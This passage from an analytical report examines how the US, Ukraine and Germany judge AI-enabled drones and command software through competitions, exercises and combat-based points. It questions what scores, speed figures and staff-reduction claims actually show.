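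The individual orders support the tracker. Those in the table below add up to 18,160 drones, and the total would reach only 23,160 even if Napatree and Halo had each received the maximum of 2,500. The figure of 30,000 matches officials' plan to spend $150 million at $5,000 per drone. Officials may have held back the rest of the money for companies that delivered early, since Neros later received a bonus order for 2,000 more drones.

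| Rank | Company | Score | Drones ordered | Delivery by 25 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Skycutter | 99.3 | Up to 2,500 | Incomplete, delivered drones awaiting inspection |
| 2 | Neros | 87.5 | 2,400 | Complete in early July |
| 3 | Napatree | 80.3 | Not listed | None recorded (order now under Perennial Autonomy) |
| 4 | ModalAI | 77.7 | 2,240 | Incomplete, delivered drones awaiting inspection |
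| 5 | Auterion | 77.0 | 2,160 | Incomplete |
| 6 | Ukrainian Defense Drones | 72.9 | 2,000 | Complete, awaiting inspection |
| 7 | Griffon Aerospace | 72.0 | 1,920 | Complete |
| 8 | Nokturnal AI | 70.3 | 1,840 | Incomplete |
| 9 | Halo Aeronautics | 70.2 | Not listed | Incomplete |
| 10 | Ascent AeroSystems | 70.1 | 1,600 | Incomplete |
| 11 | Farage Precision | 70.0 | 1,500 | Incomplete |

By that date the deadline had passed and the companies had delivered 13,440 drones, or 60 per cent of the tracker's total. The three companies that had completed their deliveries came second, sixth and seventh in the competition. Scores therefore poorly predicted prompt delivery, even though they took production capacity into account. Evaluators had judged Ascent the most ready for production, but it had not yet delivered all of its 1,600 drones.

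Inside Unmanned Systems blames a shortage of motors, batteries, chips and other parts that meet American rules against Chinese components. A factory inspection in February could hardly have measured that shortage, because it became severe only when 11 companies started buying the same parts at once. The programme was meant to create this demand so that American suppliers would expand. On that view, some late deliveries are an accepted consequence, though they might still be a problem for a brigade waiting for its drones.

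### A harder second round

For the second phase, officials added a production test. Companies first applied on paper, declaring that their drones met the minimum requirements. They could enter for deep strike against targets 5 to 20 kilometres away, for close-quarters fighting in buildings, trenches and tunnels, or for both.

In June, 49 companies brought 79 systems to a qualifier at Camp Grayling, Michigan. Each company paid its own costs, brought 20 drones and supplied the pilots. Deep-strike drones had to fly at least 10 kilometres. Close-quarters drones had to enter a building through a window and reach the next room amid radio interference like that of a city. Evaluators then scored the drones on increasingly difficult lanes and planned to advance about ten for each mission.

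The successful companies received a fixed-price order for 120 drones, due two weeks before the final. S2MARTS warned that a company that missed the date would be disqualified and not paid. Requiring delivery tests production better than an inspection does, though 120 drones is far fewer than 8,000. Troops then flew these factory-delivered drones, rather than hand-built demonstration models, in training and in the final.

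The final, Gauntlet II, took place at Fort Carson, Colorado, in late summer. Military operators trained for about three days, up from two hours in the first round. S2MARTS had told companies that they would not know the full scenarios in advance and should not expect to talk to the operators during them. Metz said beforehand that a military counter-drone team would attack the drones with heavy jamming and disrupt satellite navigation throughout the missions. The plans also included night flights.

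Evaluators again combined mission performance, operators' opinions, production and compliance with rules on where parts come from. This time the request stated that the scoring method and calculations "will not be shared". Secrecy makes it harder for a company to tune its drone to the formula instead of the mission. It also prevents companies, Congress and anyone else from checking whether a leaderboard ranking reflects hits on targets.

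Operators flew 1,858 sorties with 23 drone models from 19 companies, as Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*. That is about 81 sorties per model, more than twice as many as in the first round. The department planned to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners. The order sizes below are S2MARTS projections from before the event.

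| Place | Deep strike ($4,500 per drone) | Close quarters ($3,500 per drone) | Projected order in each category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Perennial Autonomy | Neros | 8,000 |
| 2 | Hyperscale | ORQA US | 7,000 |
| 3 | Neros | XTEND Reality | 6,000 |
| 4 | Skycutter | Vector | 5,000 |
| 5 | Swarm Defense Technologies | ModalAI | 4,000 |

Military Times reported orders for two companies, and both fit this schedule. Perennial received an order for 8,000 drones. Neros received one for 14,000, which equals 8,000 for its first place plus 6,000 for its third. The largest step is at the bottom of the table. In deep strike, moving from sixth to fifth place adds 4,000 drones, or $18 million before munitions, while moving from fifth to fourth adds 1,000.

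### Who rose and who fell

Only four of the 11 first-round winners won again, one of them under another name. Napatree's place went to Perennial, a company linked to the same backer, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Skycutter, which came first overall in the first round, came fourth in deep strike and missed the top five in close quarters. Auterion, Griffon, Ascent and Ukrainian Defense Drones all reached the final but won no place. XTEND, Vector and Swarm Defense won places after earning no order in the first round.

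Griffon and Ukrainian Defense Drones were two of the three companies that had completed their first orders. Perennial came first in deep strike despite having no deliveries recorded in August. S2MARTS had warned that late deliveries might affect later awards, but there is no sign that they had much effect here. However, the tracker understates Perennial's experience as a manufacturer, because the company had delivered other attack drones directly to American units.

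These movements do not show how much any drone improved or got worse. The first round looked for models that were good at both missions, while the second let companies enter specialised ones. The drones also faced different rivals, and companies had been encouraged to change their drones even between the qualifier and the final. Companies also had to stop using Chinese motors and batteries, which could alter a drone's range or handling.

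Skycutter's case shows how hard the comparison is. It won the first round with the Shrike 10 Fiber, which it makes with the Ukrainian company SkyFall. The pilot controls this drone through a cable that unspools behind it, so trees and jammers do not affect the link. After the first round, Inside Unmanned Systems suggested that adding electronic warfare to the competition might increase the advantage of such drones. But in the qualifier for the second round, S2MARTS required cable-controlled drones to fly both with and without their cable. That requirement may have reduced Skycutter's lead, or its rivals may have caught up.

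Officials announced a large gain in range. All 11 models in the deep-strike final "made it to 15 km", they wrote, whereas only 24 per cent of drones had reached 10 kilometres in the first round. The two figures measure different things, but an improvement is believable, and the first-round figure shows how often those drones fell short of the programme's own target distance.

The qualifier required drones to reach 10 kilometres, so most of the weaker long-range drones were eliminated before the final and could not lower the second figure. The first round had included drones designed for agility in buildings, and its operators had much less training and flew among the pines. Officials also counted "platforms" for one figure and "drones" for the other, and a platform can count as reaching 15 kilometres if just one of its many flights does. The announcement did not give the share of flights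 that hit a target at that distance, with or without jamming.

The programme has since extended the format to bomber drones, which drop munitions and return, in an extra round called Gauntlet 2.5. Company pilots flew a qualifier before military operators took over. Eight companies, six of them Ukrainian, competed for about $32 million in orders at Camp Grayling on 13 November 2026, according to Shephard's *Pentagon’s bomber UAV trials test how fast industry can respond*. Swarm Defense, one of the other two, had developed its prototype in two and a half weeks. No ranking appears to have been published.

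### How much of the score belongs to the AI

The department describes the 200,000 drones it wants as "artificial intelligence-enabled", but a drone did not need AI to win. S2MARTS listed features of interest for the second round, including automatic target recognition, terminal guidance, control of several drones by one operator and the ability to continue a mission after the radio link fails. It told companies that none of these was mandatory, but that it expected drones with such features to do better than simple ones piloted manually throughout.

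Public descriptions of the leading entries vary in reliability. Inside Unmanned Systems guessed the identity of some first-round drones from their makers' other products, and the claims about the second round come from the winners.

- Skycutter's winning drone relied on a cable and a human pilot. The Shrike family includes a version with automatic terminal guidance, but the company entered the cable version.
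- Napatree's entry probably had terminal guidance, to judge from Merops, an interceptor drone by the same group that steers itself without a radio link.
- ModalAI appears to have entered a drone that can navigate without satellite signals by using its cameras and motion sensors.
- Auterion probably entered a drone that could run its software for terminal guidance and swarms.
- Neros said that its second-round drone, the Archer AI, can fly itself to a target that the operator has selected.
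- Perennial claimed "precise, autonomous engagement" for its deep-strike winner, without explaining which decisions the drone made alone.

Most of these descriptions are about steering towards a target that a person has already chosen. They give little evidence of whether any winner could reliably recognise a tank or tell one from a truck.

Metz said that many successful attacks in the first round used some form of automated terminal guidance, and that some of the best performers were cable-controlled drones. Pilots tend to lose the video when a drone descends behind trees or buildings. A cable prevents this, while terminal guidance lets the drone finish the attack without video, but an evaluator who records a hit gives both the same credit.

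The published categories include no separate score for AI. S2MARTS told companies that it would evaluate the entire system, including ground equipment and any supporting aircraft, on qualities such as strike accuracy, speed and the mental load on the operator. Each of these depends on the hardware and the pilot as well as the software. Companies could book extra time to demonstrate functions that the standard lanes did not cover, and officials could consider those demonstrations, but they are weaker evidence than a task that every entrant attempted.

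Having only two hours of training may have favoured partly automated drones in the first round, because manual FPV flying takes a lot of practice. But Skycutter won with a piloted drone. Its co-founder, Vincent Gardner, told Axios that many rivals had brought "quite overengineered solutions" (*U.K.-Ukraine duo beats Americans at their own drone game*, 2026). He has a product to sell, but the result is consistent with his view.

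The cable-controlled drones were run with and without their cable, so evaluators could see how much the cable contributed. S2MARTS listed no matching comparison for terminal guidance, in which the same drone would attack with the function on and then off. The public rankings don't let analysts separate these effects. However, S2MARTS preferred ground equipment that sends out live video and flight data, so the department may hold recordings that would let analysts separate some of them.

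### The case against paper requirements

Mission results decided which drones the department bought, according to a statement on the programme's website quoted by DefenseScoop. The programme office argues that troops designed the missions around what they need now, and that buying from detailed technical requirements instead would have discouraged companies from finding their own solutions.

In the first round, some drones that on paper should have managed the tasks did badly because their controls were confusing or their instructions poor, according to Metz. A specification for range and payload would have missed these problems, and a test with company pilots probably would have too. Officials also warned that a powerful drone that is hard to fly could score below a less capable one that is easier to use, which is a sensible preference for a weapon meant for ordinary infantry.

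The same officials called the ranking "a snapshot of how the invited vendors performed" and denied that it identified the best drones in the industry, or even in America. They noted that design choices affect results, so a fixed-wing drone and a quadcopter will perform differently inside a building. Companies that failed could try again in later phases.

Competition results also go out of date. At a Senate hearing in March, Jeanne Shaheen pointed out that Gauntlets are six months apart, while Ukrainian manufacturers had told her they changed their drones every two weeks. Metz answered that Ukrainian companies had taken part in the competition and would probably win orders. Their participation brings in their experience but does not shorten the interval between Gauntlets. S2MARTS allows design changes within a phase, and requires companies to update their training materials when a change affects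 how troops use or maintain the drone. The drones that reach a unit after five months may therefore differ from those that won the order.

Officials still used this snapshot of performance to place orders of very different sizes, mainly according to rank. The qualifier set minimum standards for distance and for entering a building, but S2MARTS published no minimum hit rate for the final. It reserved the right to choose fewer than five winners in each category, which would let officials reject a weak field, but in September they filled all ten places.

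## How exercises with troops are used to choose command software

Command software supports a staff's decisions and passes orders to the guns. Its effect is harder to judge than a drone's, because an evaluator on a range can see whether a drone hit its target, but a staff may plan well or badly for reasons unrelated to the software.

The usefulness of command software partly depends on how many people use it and how busy they are. One officer with a laptop can find out whether the map is readable, but not whether it stays accurate when thousands of soldiers report to it over failing radio links. In December 2025 Major General Patrick Ellis, commander of the US Army's 4th Infantry Division, told The Washington Times (2025) that a first sergeant kept the status of a whole unit on a piece of ration-pack cardboard behind a radio. A laboratory test would not have revealed that problem, because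 its prepared data set would already have been in the computer.

Armies judge command software largely in unit exercises, where staffs, networks and ordinary workloads are all present. They still have to decide what to measure.

### What the usual measures leave out

| Measure | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Time from detection to firing | How quickly information passes through the staff | Whether the target was what the staff thought it was, and whether another target mattered more |
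| Number of connected devices | How far the network has spread | Whether soldiers use the devices, and whether the data on them are correct |
| Staff needed | How many posts a headquarters might save | Work that has moved to another headquarters or to the supplier's engineers |
| User ratings | Whether soldiers find the software clear and helpful | Errors that the users never noticed |
| Objectives met | Progress against the plan for the event | How hard the objectives were, and how much the missed ones mattered |

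The Army's leaders put speed first. In the U.S. Army's *Army leaders*, General Christopher LaNeve described the aim of the largest exercise as testing "decision speed at the operational level, at scale". Speed matters because forces in Ukraine risk being fired on if they stay in one place for more than seven or eight minutes, so a staff that needs 20 minutes to approve a strike will often hit a position the target has already left.

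A faster staff can make more mistakes. Suppose a staff approves ten targets an hour and gets one wrong, but with new software approves 60 and gets nine wrong. Each hour it makes 42 more correct strikes and eight more mistaken ones. A commander might accept the extra mistakes if they hit empty fields, but not if they hit friendly troops. The average time per target does not show which they hit.

Exercise staff are well placed to measure targeting errors, because they know where the opposing force really was. They could check afterwards whether each target existed, whether it had moved, and whether the chosen weapon endangered anyone nearby. The US Army and its suppliers have instead publicised results on their new command system's speed and scale, and on soldiers' opinions of it.

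### A prototype and 26 fire missions

GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) describes the four layers of that system, Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2). The transport layer consists of radios and satellite links, and the infrastructure layer consists of computers and cloud storage. The data layer gives every program a common source of information, and the application layer consists of the programs that soldiers see.

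In July 2025 Anduril, which makes drones and military software, won an other transaction agreement to build a prototype for the 4th Infantry Division. Taylor (2025) reports in *Next Generation Command and Control prototype to be developed for U.S. Army* that Anduril valued the agreement at $99.6 million and said the award followed an 18-month competitive evaluation. Anduril's partners included Palantir, a data analysis company, and Microsoft.

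The division then tried the prototype in a series of exercises called Ivy Sting. The first, at Fort Carson, Colorado, in September 2025, concentrated on artillery. Under the old method, four staff groups in turn vet a target, check the airspace and choose a weapon, pick an artillery unit, and work out the firing data. A new program, the Artillery Execution Suite (AXS), was meant to speed this up. According to the Army's own account, *‘It’s about lethal formations’* (Heininger, 2025), AXS arrived on a Sunday night, and soldiers trained on it the next day and fired with it that afternoon.

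Anduril counted 26 live howitzer missions and said that crews using AXS were digitally ready in under 30 seconds, while crews on the old system often had to fix their connections first. Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril and U.S. Army showcase next-gen command and control with NGC2* repeats both claims. Heininger confirms a side-by-side firing but gives no count of missions.

The direct comparison involved far fewer than 26 missions. Breaking Defense's *In NGC2 first, Army uses beta artillery data tool in howitzer strike* (2025), written after a visit to Fort Carson, reports that the division used each system against one target. The clearest evidence of a difference came from a rehearsal a few days earlier, when soldiers spent more than two hours repairing the old system because of a fault in how it counts days. The new system was online before the crew had finished digging in the gun.

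Crews would notice that difference, and officials described the date fault as fairly common. But the trouble occurred on one morning, with software that entered service in 1995. The old system also used old communications equipment, so the radios may account for part of the gap. Anduril's 30 seconds cover only the last part of the process, getting ready to fire, and do not include finding the target, identifying it or clearing the airspace.

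Ellis told reporters that the event had no single criterion for success or failure, and that the unit had already succeeded by firing earlier than planned. Officials described the event as validating the system rather than stressing it. For instance, the staff did not have to choose between several weapons. These limits are sensible for a first attempt with beta software, but they make the results weak evidence for buying it.

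### What the exercise did not measure

On 5 September 2025, ten days before the first shot, Gabriele Chiulli, chief technology officer in the office of the Army's chief information officer, warned in a memo that the prototype was insecure. Chiulli wrote that the Army should treat it as "very high risk" because an enemy might gain lasting access to it without anyone noticing.

BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025), a Reuters report, says that any authorised user could open all applications and data, regardless of clearance, and that the system kept no log of what users did. The system also hosted outside companies' applications that the Army had not assessed for security. One contained 25 high-severity vulnerabilities, and three others each had more than 200 vulnerabilities that still needed review. Chiulli also saw "a rush to get capabilities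 into the system" without proper oversight, as quoted in Pomerleau's *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*.

The replies came within days of the memo's publication in October. Chiulli's superior, Leonel Garciga, said the memo was part of a process that had helped the Army rank and reduce its security problems. Anduril called the memo an outdated snapshot and said normal development had already dealt with the concerns. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform.

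Early prototypes usually have security faults, and the memo shows that someone inside the Army was looking for them. A fast fire mission doesn't show that a network is secure. A crew could have been ready in 30 seconds while an enemy was reading the network, and every measurement taken at Ivy Sting 1 would have been the same.

The Army has since described stricter checks. Officials told Axios that every application now goes through code scans and a risk assessment before it enters the system (*How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future*, 2026). In one recent test, monitoring tools detected an application behaving oddly and isolated it automatically. These are the Army's own statements, and no outside tester has publicly confirmed that the faults in the memo are gone.

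### From one battery to a division

The exercises grew through the winter. At Ivy Sting 3, in December, the division met 11 of 13 critical objectives by its own count. It also attempted a demanding live-fire exercise for artillery platoons on the move, which Ellis called "massively aspirational". The guns fired, but AXS could not yet calculate all the missions. One soldier dismissed the event as an "admin shoot", meaning it met a formal requirement but was not hard training. Ellis pointed out that the missing code was not due until January.

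An officer in the cell that clears strikes told The Washington Times that his work had gone "from minutes to, right now, seconds". The old process could take as long as 20 minutes. His account covers the time to approve a strike, while Anduril's claim about Ivy Sting 1 covers the time to prepare the gun, so a buyer cannot combine the two into a single figure for the whole process. The account also comes from a single officer, speaking during a press visit.

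The Army Test and Evaluation Command, which is part of the Army but separate from the office that develops NGC2, wrote detailed reports after several of the exercises. These are the closest thing to an independent assessment. GAO summarises one of them, on an Ivy Sting event held in January and February 2026. The testers found progress in all four layers, including in the AI applications, and judged the transport layer resilient and effective, though "not stressed to the fullest capacity". They said later events should examine the system's vulnerabilities and how the data layer and cloud work together when communications are poor.

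Anduril's figures, reposted by MilitaryLeak (2026), help explain the remark about capacity. Only about ten soldiers' devices were connected through the company's Lattice software at Ivy Sting 5, the last of the series, compared with more than 2,500 at the next exercise, Ivy Mass. Anduril also reports that the number of computers in vehicles and command posts rose from about 65 to more than 130, though Military Times puts the later figure at over 160. The winter tests had therefore put very little of the eventual load on the network.

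Ivy Mass, held in Colorado in May 2026, was a much better test. Two brigades fought a live opposing force with a third in support, and a red team attacked their networks with jamming and simulated cyber attacks. In *Ivy Mass exercises NGC2 at division scale*, an Army account, Bailey and Walker (2026) list three goals: cutting the average time from sensor to decision, reducing the mental load on soldiers, and keeping essential systems available under attack. All three can be measured, but the account gives no before-and-after figures for any of them. The company that connected the Army's devices reports how many it connected, but that count doesn't show how much faster or better the division made decisions.

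### Choosing the data layer before the largest test

On 22 June the Army put Anduril in charge of a common data layer for NGC2, with Palantir and a smaller company, Raft, as partners. The choice falls under a ten-year contract worth up to $20 billion that the Army signed with Anduril in March, according to DefenseScoop (2026). The Army said in *Army and industry align on common data baseline* that ten months of feedback and data from exercises had informed the decision.

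Lockheed Martin, the second candidate, led a parallel prototype with the 25th Infantry Division, whose exercises were called Lightning Surge. Unlike drones in a competitive trial, the two prototypes never did the same tasks under the same conditions, although *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years* (Lawrence, 2026) describes Anduril as having beaten Lockheed.

According to the U.S. Army's *Army announces additional competitive award for Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2)*, Lockheed's agreement covered only the data layer, which had to run on equipment the 25th Infantry Division already had. Anduril's agreement covered all four layers. Anduril worked with tanks and armoured vehicles in Colorado, and Lockheed worked with light infantry in the Pacific. If officers in one division were happier with their system, the reason could have been the data layer, the newer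 radios, the terrain or the engineers who came with the product. The Army has not published scores for either team.

That may matter less than it would for a drone. The Army never promised a contest with one winner, and Lockheed still leads the work at the 25th Infantry Division, using the common data layer. A common layer is also valuable because everyone uses it, so choosing a good one early could be better than choosing the best one two years later. But the choice is hard to reverse, because companies write their applications for the chosen layer and other purchases start to depend on it.

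In the U.S. Army's *Project Convergence-Capstone 6*, David Meyer, an official at the command that plans the Army's experiments, said that anyone who brings the Army a sensor must now first answer whether it "talks" to NGC2. He said nobody had asked this a year and a half earlier, and called it a basic entry requirement for buying equipment. Exercise results for NGC2 were thus already shaping the choice of many other products before a whole division had fought with it.

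### Ten days in the Mojave Desert

The largest test, Project Convergence Capstone 6, came a month after the data layer decision. It brought about 10,000 people and more than 90 technologies to Fort Irwin, California, for ten days in July. The 4th Infantry Division fought a dedicated opposing force in extreme heat.

Reporters who spent time with the troops saw both uses and faults. Soldiers liked the live tracking of friendly positions and some of the AI applications, and the system helped make command posts smaller, according to DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026). But hardware overheated, and some soldiers cooled their antennas with T-shirts soaked in iced water. Connections also failed fairly often, and some applications did not show all the data soldiers needed. Axios found other soldiers keeping maps on whiteboards as a backup because they were still learning to use their tablets.

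Capstone 6 was good at exposing problems like these, but much less suited to measuring the benefit of the new command system, NGC2. Ellis had said in December that he would not take the older command systems to Fort Irwin. This forced the division to rely on NGC2, but it also meant that NGC2 could not be compared with the older systems there. If the division had made decisions faster than usual, its year of practice might have been the reason. With 90 other technologies in use, it would also have been hard to tell how much of any improvement came from NGC2.

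On 29 July, the day the event ended, the Army announced that NGC2 was ready to scale across the force. Testers could not have finished a full evaluation report by then. The officers were more guarded than the announcement. Ellis called the system "functional but not optimized", and LaNeve said the Army would drop anything that had not performed as advertised. Officials did not name any product they would drop.

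Army Secretary Dan Driscoll defended going ahead anyway by calling delay the greater risk, as Hegseth had when defending faster buying. He said the side that senses a target, processes the data and strikes fastest wins. Even an unfinished replacement may be an improvement for a headquarters still using separate systems for artillery, supply and airspace. But if speed is both the reason for buying the system and the main thing its exercises measure, the Army can meet its own standard without finding out whether its commanders make better decisions.

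### The order that followed

The Army awarded Anduril a new contract on 30 September 2026. The base period is worth $162.8 million and pays for extending the data layer to I Corps, a headquarters responsible for forces in the Pacific. Options could raise the total to $1.8 billion over five years. Anduril announced these figures, and an Army spokesperson told Lawrence that the service had nothing to add. Two weeks later the Army announced $93.6 million in one-year awards to nine companies for applications (Ceder, 2026, *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*).

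The structure of the Anduril contract suits the evidence fairly well. The base period is only 9 per cent of the maximum, so the Army can watch the software at I Corps before it commits the rest. It will need to, because results from a single division in the desert at Fort Irwin show little about how the software will perform there. I Corps has units thousands of miles apart, with long and easily broken links between them, and Anduril itself calls this a significantly harder problem than the one at Fort Irwin.

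The choice of layer also fits what the exercises showed. The hardware had the most trouble at Fort Irwin, and Joe Welch, the official in charge of command systems, told DefenseScoop that data and applications for higher headquarters are easier to provide than radios and computers for troops at the front. But according to GAO, 89 per cent of the $3.3 billion that the Army requested for NGC2 in fiscal year 2026 was for transport and infrastructure, the harder part, and only 4 per cent was for the data layer.

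GAO examined whether the Army could afford to give the software to everyone, but did not test the software itself. It found that the Army did not know whether it could. The Army aimed to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal year 2032, but had no list of which units would get the system in which year and no estimate of its lifetime cost. The Army estimates that equipping the 4th Infantry Division alone costs over $1 billion. At that price, 11 divisions would cost more than $11 billion, not counting the corps or upkeep, though lighter divisions should cost less.

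The department agreed with both of GAO's recommendations and said the Army had since written a schedule to 2032 (Edwards, 2026, *GAO Offers Recommendations for Army Network Modernization*). Congress had been asking similar questions for months. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 held back half of the NGC2 money until the Army explained its plans for testing, buying and fielding (Defense Daily, *Lawmakers Seek To Fence Off Half Of NGC2 Funding*).

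### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The Maven Smart System, a command program that Palantir developed from Project Maven, was bought this way before NGC2. From 2020 the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps ran repeated exercises called Scarlet Dragon, in which soldiers used the system and AI to find targets and pass them to weapons. Engineers sat with the soldiers and changed the software in response to their complaints.

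Emelia Probasco studied the effort for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University in *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024). Her best-known finding is that, with Maven, the corps could reportedly match the output of the 2003 Iraq war's targeting cell with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. She describes the 2003 cell as the most efficient in US history.

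The hundred-to-one ratio compares two estimates of staff size. It does not come from a trial in which two staffs handled the same targets. The 2003 staff was running a war, in which a mistaken strike had real consequences, while the corps was mostly rehearsing. The count should also include any analysts elsewhere who prepare the intelligence that the software displays, and any engineers who keep it running. A large reduction in staff is plausible, because much of the old work was copying data from one system to another, but the ratio is too uncertain to decide how many posts a headquarters can cut.

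The corps's experience still helped Maven spread. Palantir won a $480 million contract for it, as BNN Bloomberg notes, and in 2025 the Department of Defense raised its ceiling by $795 million, to nearly $1.3 billion. NATO bought a version for its own command the same year.

### Machine plans against human plans

The US Air Force has come closer to measuring whether decisions are right. In its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) experiments, which began in 2025, battle managers at a site near Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada worked on simulated problems with and without software from several companies. Evaluators assessed both the plans and how quickly the battle managers produced them.

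Early results were mixed. Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer involved in the work, said in September 2025 that software had produced plans in about ten seconds, far faster than people, but that not all of them were workable. The Air Force later reported that in another round it rated 97 per cent of the best software's plans as viable and tactically valid, against 48 per cent of the human plans, which typically took about 19 minutes.

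Scoring the plans is better than counting devices or seconds. But the 97 per cent is for the best of several products, chosen after the results were in, while the 48 per cent is for the human teams generally. A fairer comparison would set the best software against the best team, or the average against the average. Trained battle managers also failed half the time, which is surprising. The problems may have been unusually hard, or the simulation may have presented them in a form that suited a computer. The reliability of the scores also depends heavily on whether the judges knew which plans came from a machine.

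A workable plan may still be a poor one, and a commander has to pick one from the list. If software offers ten plans and each has a 97 per cent chance of being workable, there is about a one in four chance that at least one is unworkable, assuming the errors are independent. An officer with 19 minutes would probably find the unworkable plan, but one who bought the software to decide in seconds might not.

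## How trial results compare with combat and later tests

How much weight a trial deserves in a purchase depends on how well its results have predicted later performance. To check this, an analyst needs results for the same product from both the trial and later use, with hits or faults counted the same way. Few products have public results from both.

### How Ukrainian units earn and spend points

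Ukraine bases some purchases on combat results, without a trial in between. Brave1, a government agency for defence technology, devised the Army of Drones Bonus scheme, also called ePoints. "The more you destroy, the more you receive," Brave1's chief executive, Andrii Hrytseniuk, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The state-owned outlet UNITED24 Media and Centrum.cz's *Ukrajinští velitelé objednali za bojové body techniku za 21 miliard* (2026) describe how the scheme works.

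1. A drone crew attacks a target and records the result on video.
2. The unit uploads the video to DELTA, the forces' digital battle map and communications system.
3. Brave1 verifies the hit and credits the unit with points, according to a tariff that depends on the target.
4. The unit logs in to the Brave1 Market, an online catalogue, and chooses equipment. It can contact the supplier to agree the details.
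5. The Defence Procurement Agency processes the order and the supplier delivers.

Units can also earn points for reconnaissance, supply runs and evacuating the wounded. They buy equipment in addition to what the state issues centrally, so the scheme determines only part of what they fly, though a large part. In the year from August 2025, more than 400 units ordered about 500,000 drones, ground vehicles and electronic warfare devices worth $1 billion, according to the defence ministry. The defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced that about 95 per cent of Ukraine's drone units had joined by April 2026, Euromaidan Press reported in *Ukraine’s “points-for-kills” procurement system has delivered 181,000 items to the front*.

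The 3rd Separate Assault Brigade, the first unit to use the new market, received its drones six days after ordering, according to Digital State UA's *Ukraine's Brave1 Market*. The ministry now reports an average delivery time of seven days for goods in stock. By comparison, the winners of the first American Gauntlet had five months to deliver. These delivery times do not show how fast a supplier can fix a fault, but they mean that a company whose drone stops working against a new jammer can lose orders within weeks.

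### What the points can and cannot tell a buyer

A unit that orders a drone spends points it could have used for another, and its crews will depend on the choice, so its orders are better evidence of what soldiers value than a questionnaire after an exercise. *Ukrainian computer game-style drone attack system goes ‘viral’* quotes Fedorov as saying that the videos help officials learn which targets units hit and where. Combat also produces far more data than a test range could. Fedorov put the total for 2025 at about 820,000 targets hit, including 29,000 pieces of heavy equipment, according to hi-tech.ua's *Aviation, air defense, and snipers will get E-points for enemy damage* (2026). Outsiders cannot check these claims, which come from a government at war.

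The biggest gap in the data is failures, because crews have a strong incentive to upload hits and none to upload misses. The points therefore record successes without the number of attempts. A unit that hits 100 targets with 150 drones earns as much as one that hits 100 similar targets with 400. The market partly corrects for this, because the wasteful unit has to replace more drones and will notice this if it buys them with points. But it spends no points on centrally issued drones, and the score doesn't show how many of those it lost.

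A battalion facing a Russian assault may also see more targets in a day than one in a quiet sector sees in a week. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that one battalion, commanded by an officer with the call sign Condor, ranked first in January 2025 and sixth in May. Its drones may have become less effective, but its rivals may also have improved, or the fighting may have moved. High-scoring units can also buy more drones and so make more attacks, which helps them keep scoring highly.

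Some hits are easier to prove than others. The attacking drone's video cuts out on impact, so it helps to have a second drone filming. Video can clearly show a truck burning on a road but may not show damage inside a dugout, so a product used mainly against hidden targets will look less effective than it is.

Ukraine's ePoints system changes what units attack by awarding different points for different targets. In April 2025, destroying a tank earned 40 points and killing a soldier earned six, Euromaidan Press reported, citing Politico. By August, a tank earned eight and a drone pilot 25. Officials later raised the points for killing or seriously wounding soldiers, "and it paid off", Fedorov said in The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine expands 'ePoints' system that rewards battlefield kills with weapons credits* (2026). The points are meant to influence targeting, but changing them undermines comparisons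 over time. If a drone model hits more soldiers and fewer tanks than it did a year ago, the change in points may be the reason.

The sums are large enough to influence behaviour. By November 2026 Ukraine's National Guard had collected over 1.7 million points, worth $195 million, according to Ukrinform's *Нацгвардія накопичила на Brave1 Market понад 1,7 мільйона балів за бойові результати* (2026). That is about $115 a point, so at the August 2025 tariff a unit would earn roughly $900 of equipment for a tank and $2,900 for a drone pilot. But Andriy Poltoratskyi, a unit commander, said that the competition stops as soon as the Russians launch an offensive, and that crews then do whatever best protects Ukrainian lives.

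Repeat orders are probably the most useful part of these data for a foreign buyer. If experienced units keep spending points on one drone when they could choose another, the drone they choose probably works in the conditions they face. A brigade also needs the hit rate to work out how many drones to order, but it cannot calculate that rate from the hit totals.

### Germany's trials in 2025

Germany took the more usual route of holding trials first. In April 2025 its armed forces, the Bundeswehr, announced two contracts to supply combat troops with loitering munitions for testing. These drones can wait over an area, search for a target and dive on it once the operator decides to strike. According to Janes, the Bundeswehr's leaders would use the results to decide whether to buy more or look at other suppliers.

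Three companies competed for the larger orders: Helsing, a Munich military AI company founded in 2021; Stark, a newer start-up; and Rheinmetall, a long-established arms manufacturer. In October 2025 the Bundeswehr compared their products in a secret trial at the Munster training area. According to press reports summarised by UNITED24 Media, Helsing's HX-2 drone hit its target in all 17 launches, while Stark's Virtus missed twice. Rheinmetall could not produce a working demonstrator for the German tests, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by DroneXL.

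Virtus also missed twice in Haraka Storm, a British Army exercise in Kenya held within days of its misses in Germany. One drone caught fire on impact after a battery fault. According to The Jerusalem Post, unnamed insiders told the newspaper Handelsblatt that Stark had left the range early because the tests were going badly. Helsing completed its demonstrations there. In one of the four attempts in Kenya and Germany, a Virtus missed by more than 150 metres and crashed into woodland.

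Stark told the Financial Times that the setback was "an integral part of trialling and developing new technology", according to DroneXL. That fairly describes a developmental test, but it fits less well here because the Bundeswehr was also comparing suppliers for a contract worth hundreds of millions of euros.

Results were much better in December, when the Bundeswehr tested the HX-2 and Virtus at its combat training centre in the Altmark. The reported hit rate was above 90 per cent, with at least some of the munitions flying at a target the size of a truck. According to an official statement, every manufacturer taking part scored direct hits. About two months earlier, Stark had scored no hits in four attempts.

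Stark may have fixed the drone in that time, or the December flights may have been easier. Outsiders cannot tell which, because the Bundeswehr has not published the conditions or each company's count. If Stark did fix it, a buyer who had rejected Virtus in October would have made a mistake. That possibility is a reason to treat a bad early trial as cautiously as a good one.

### The same drone at the front

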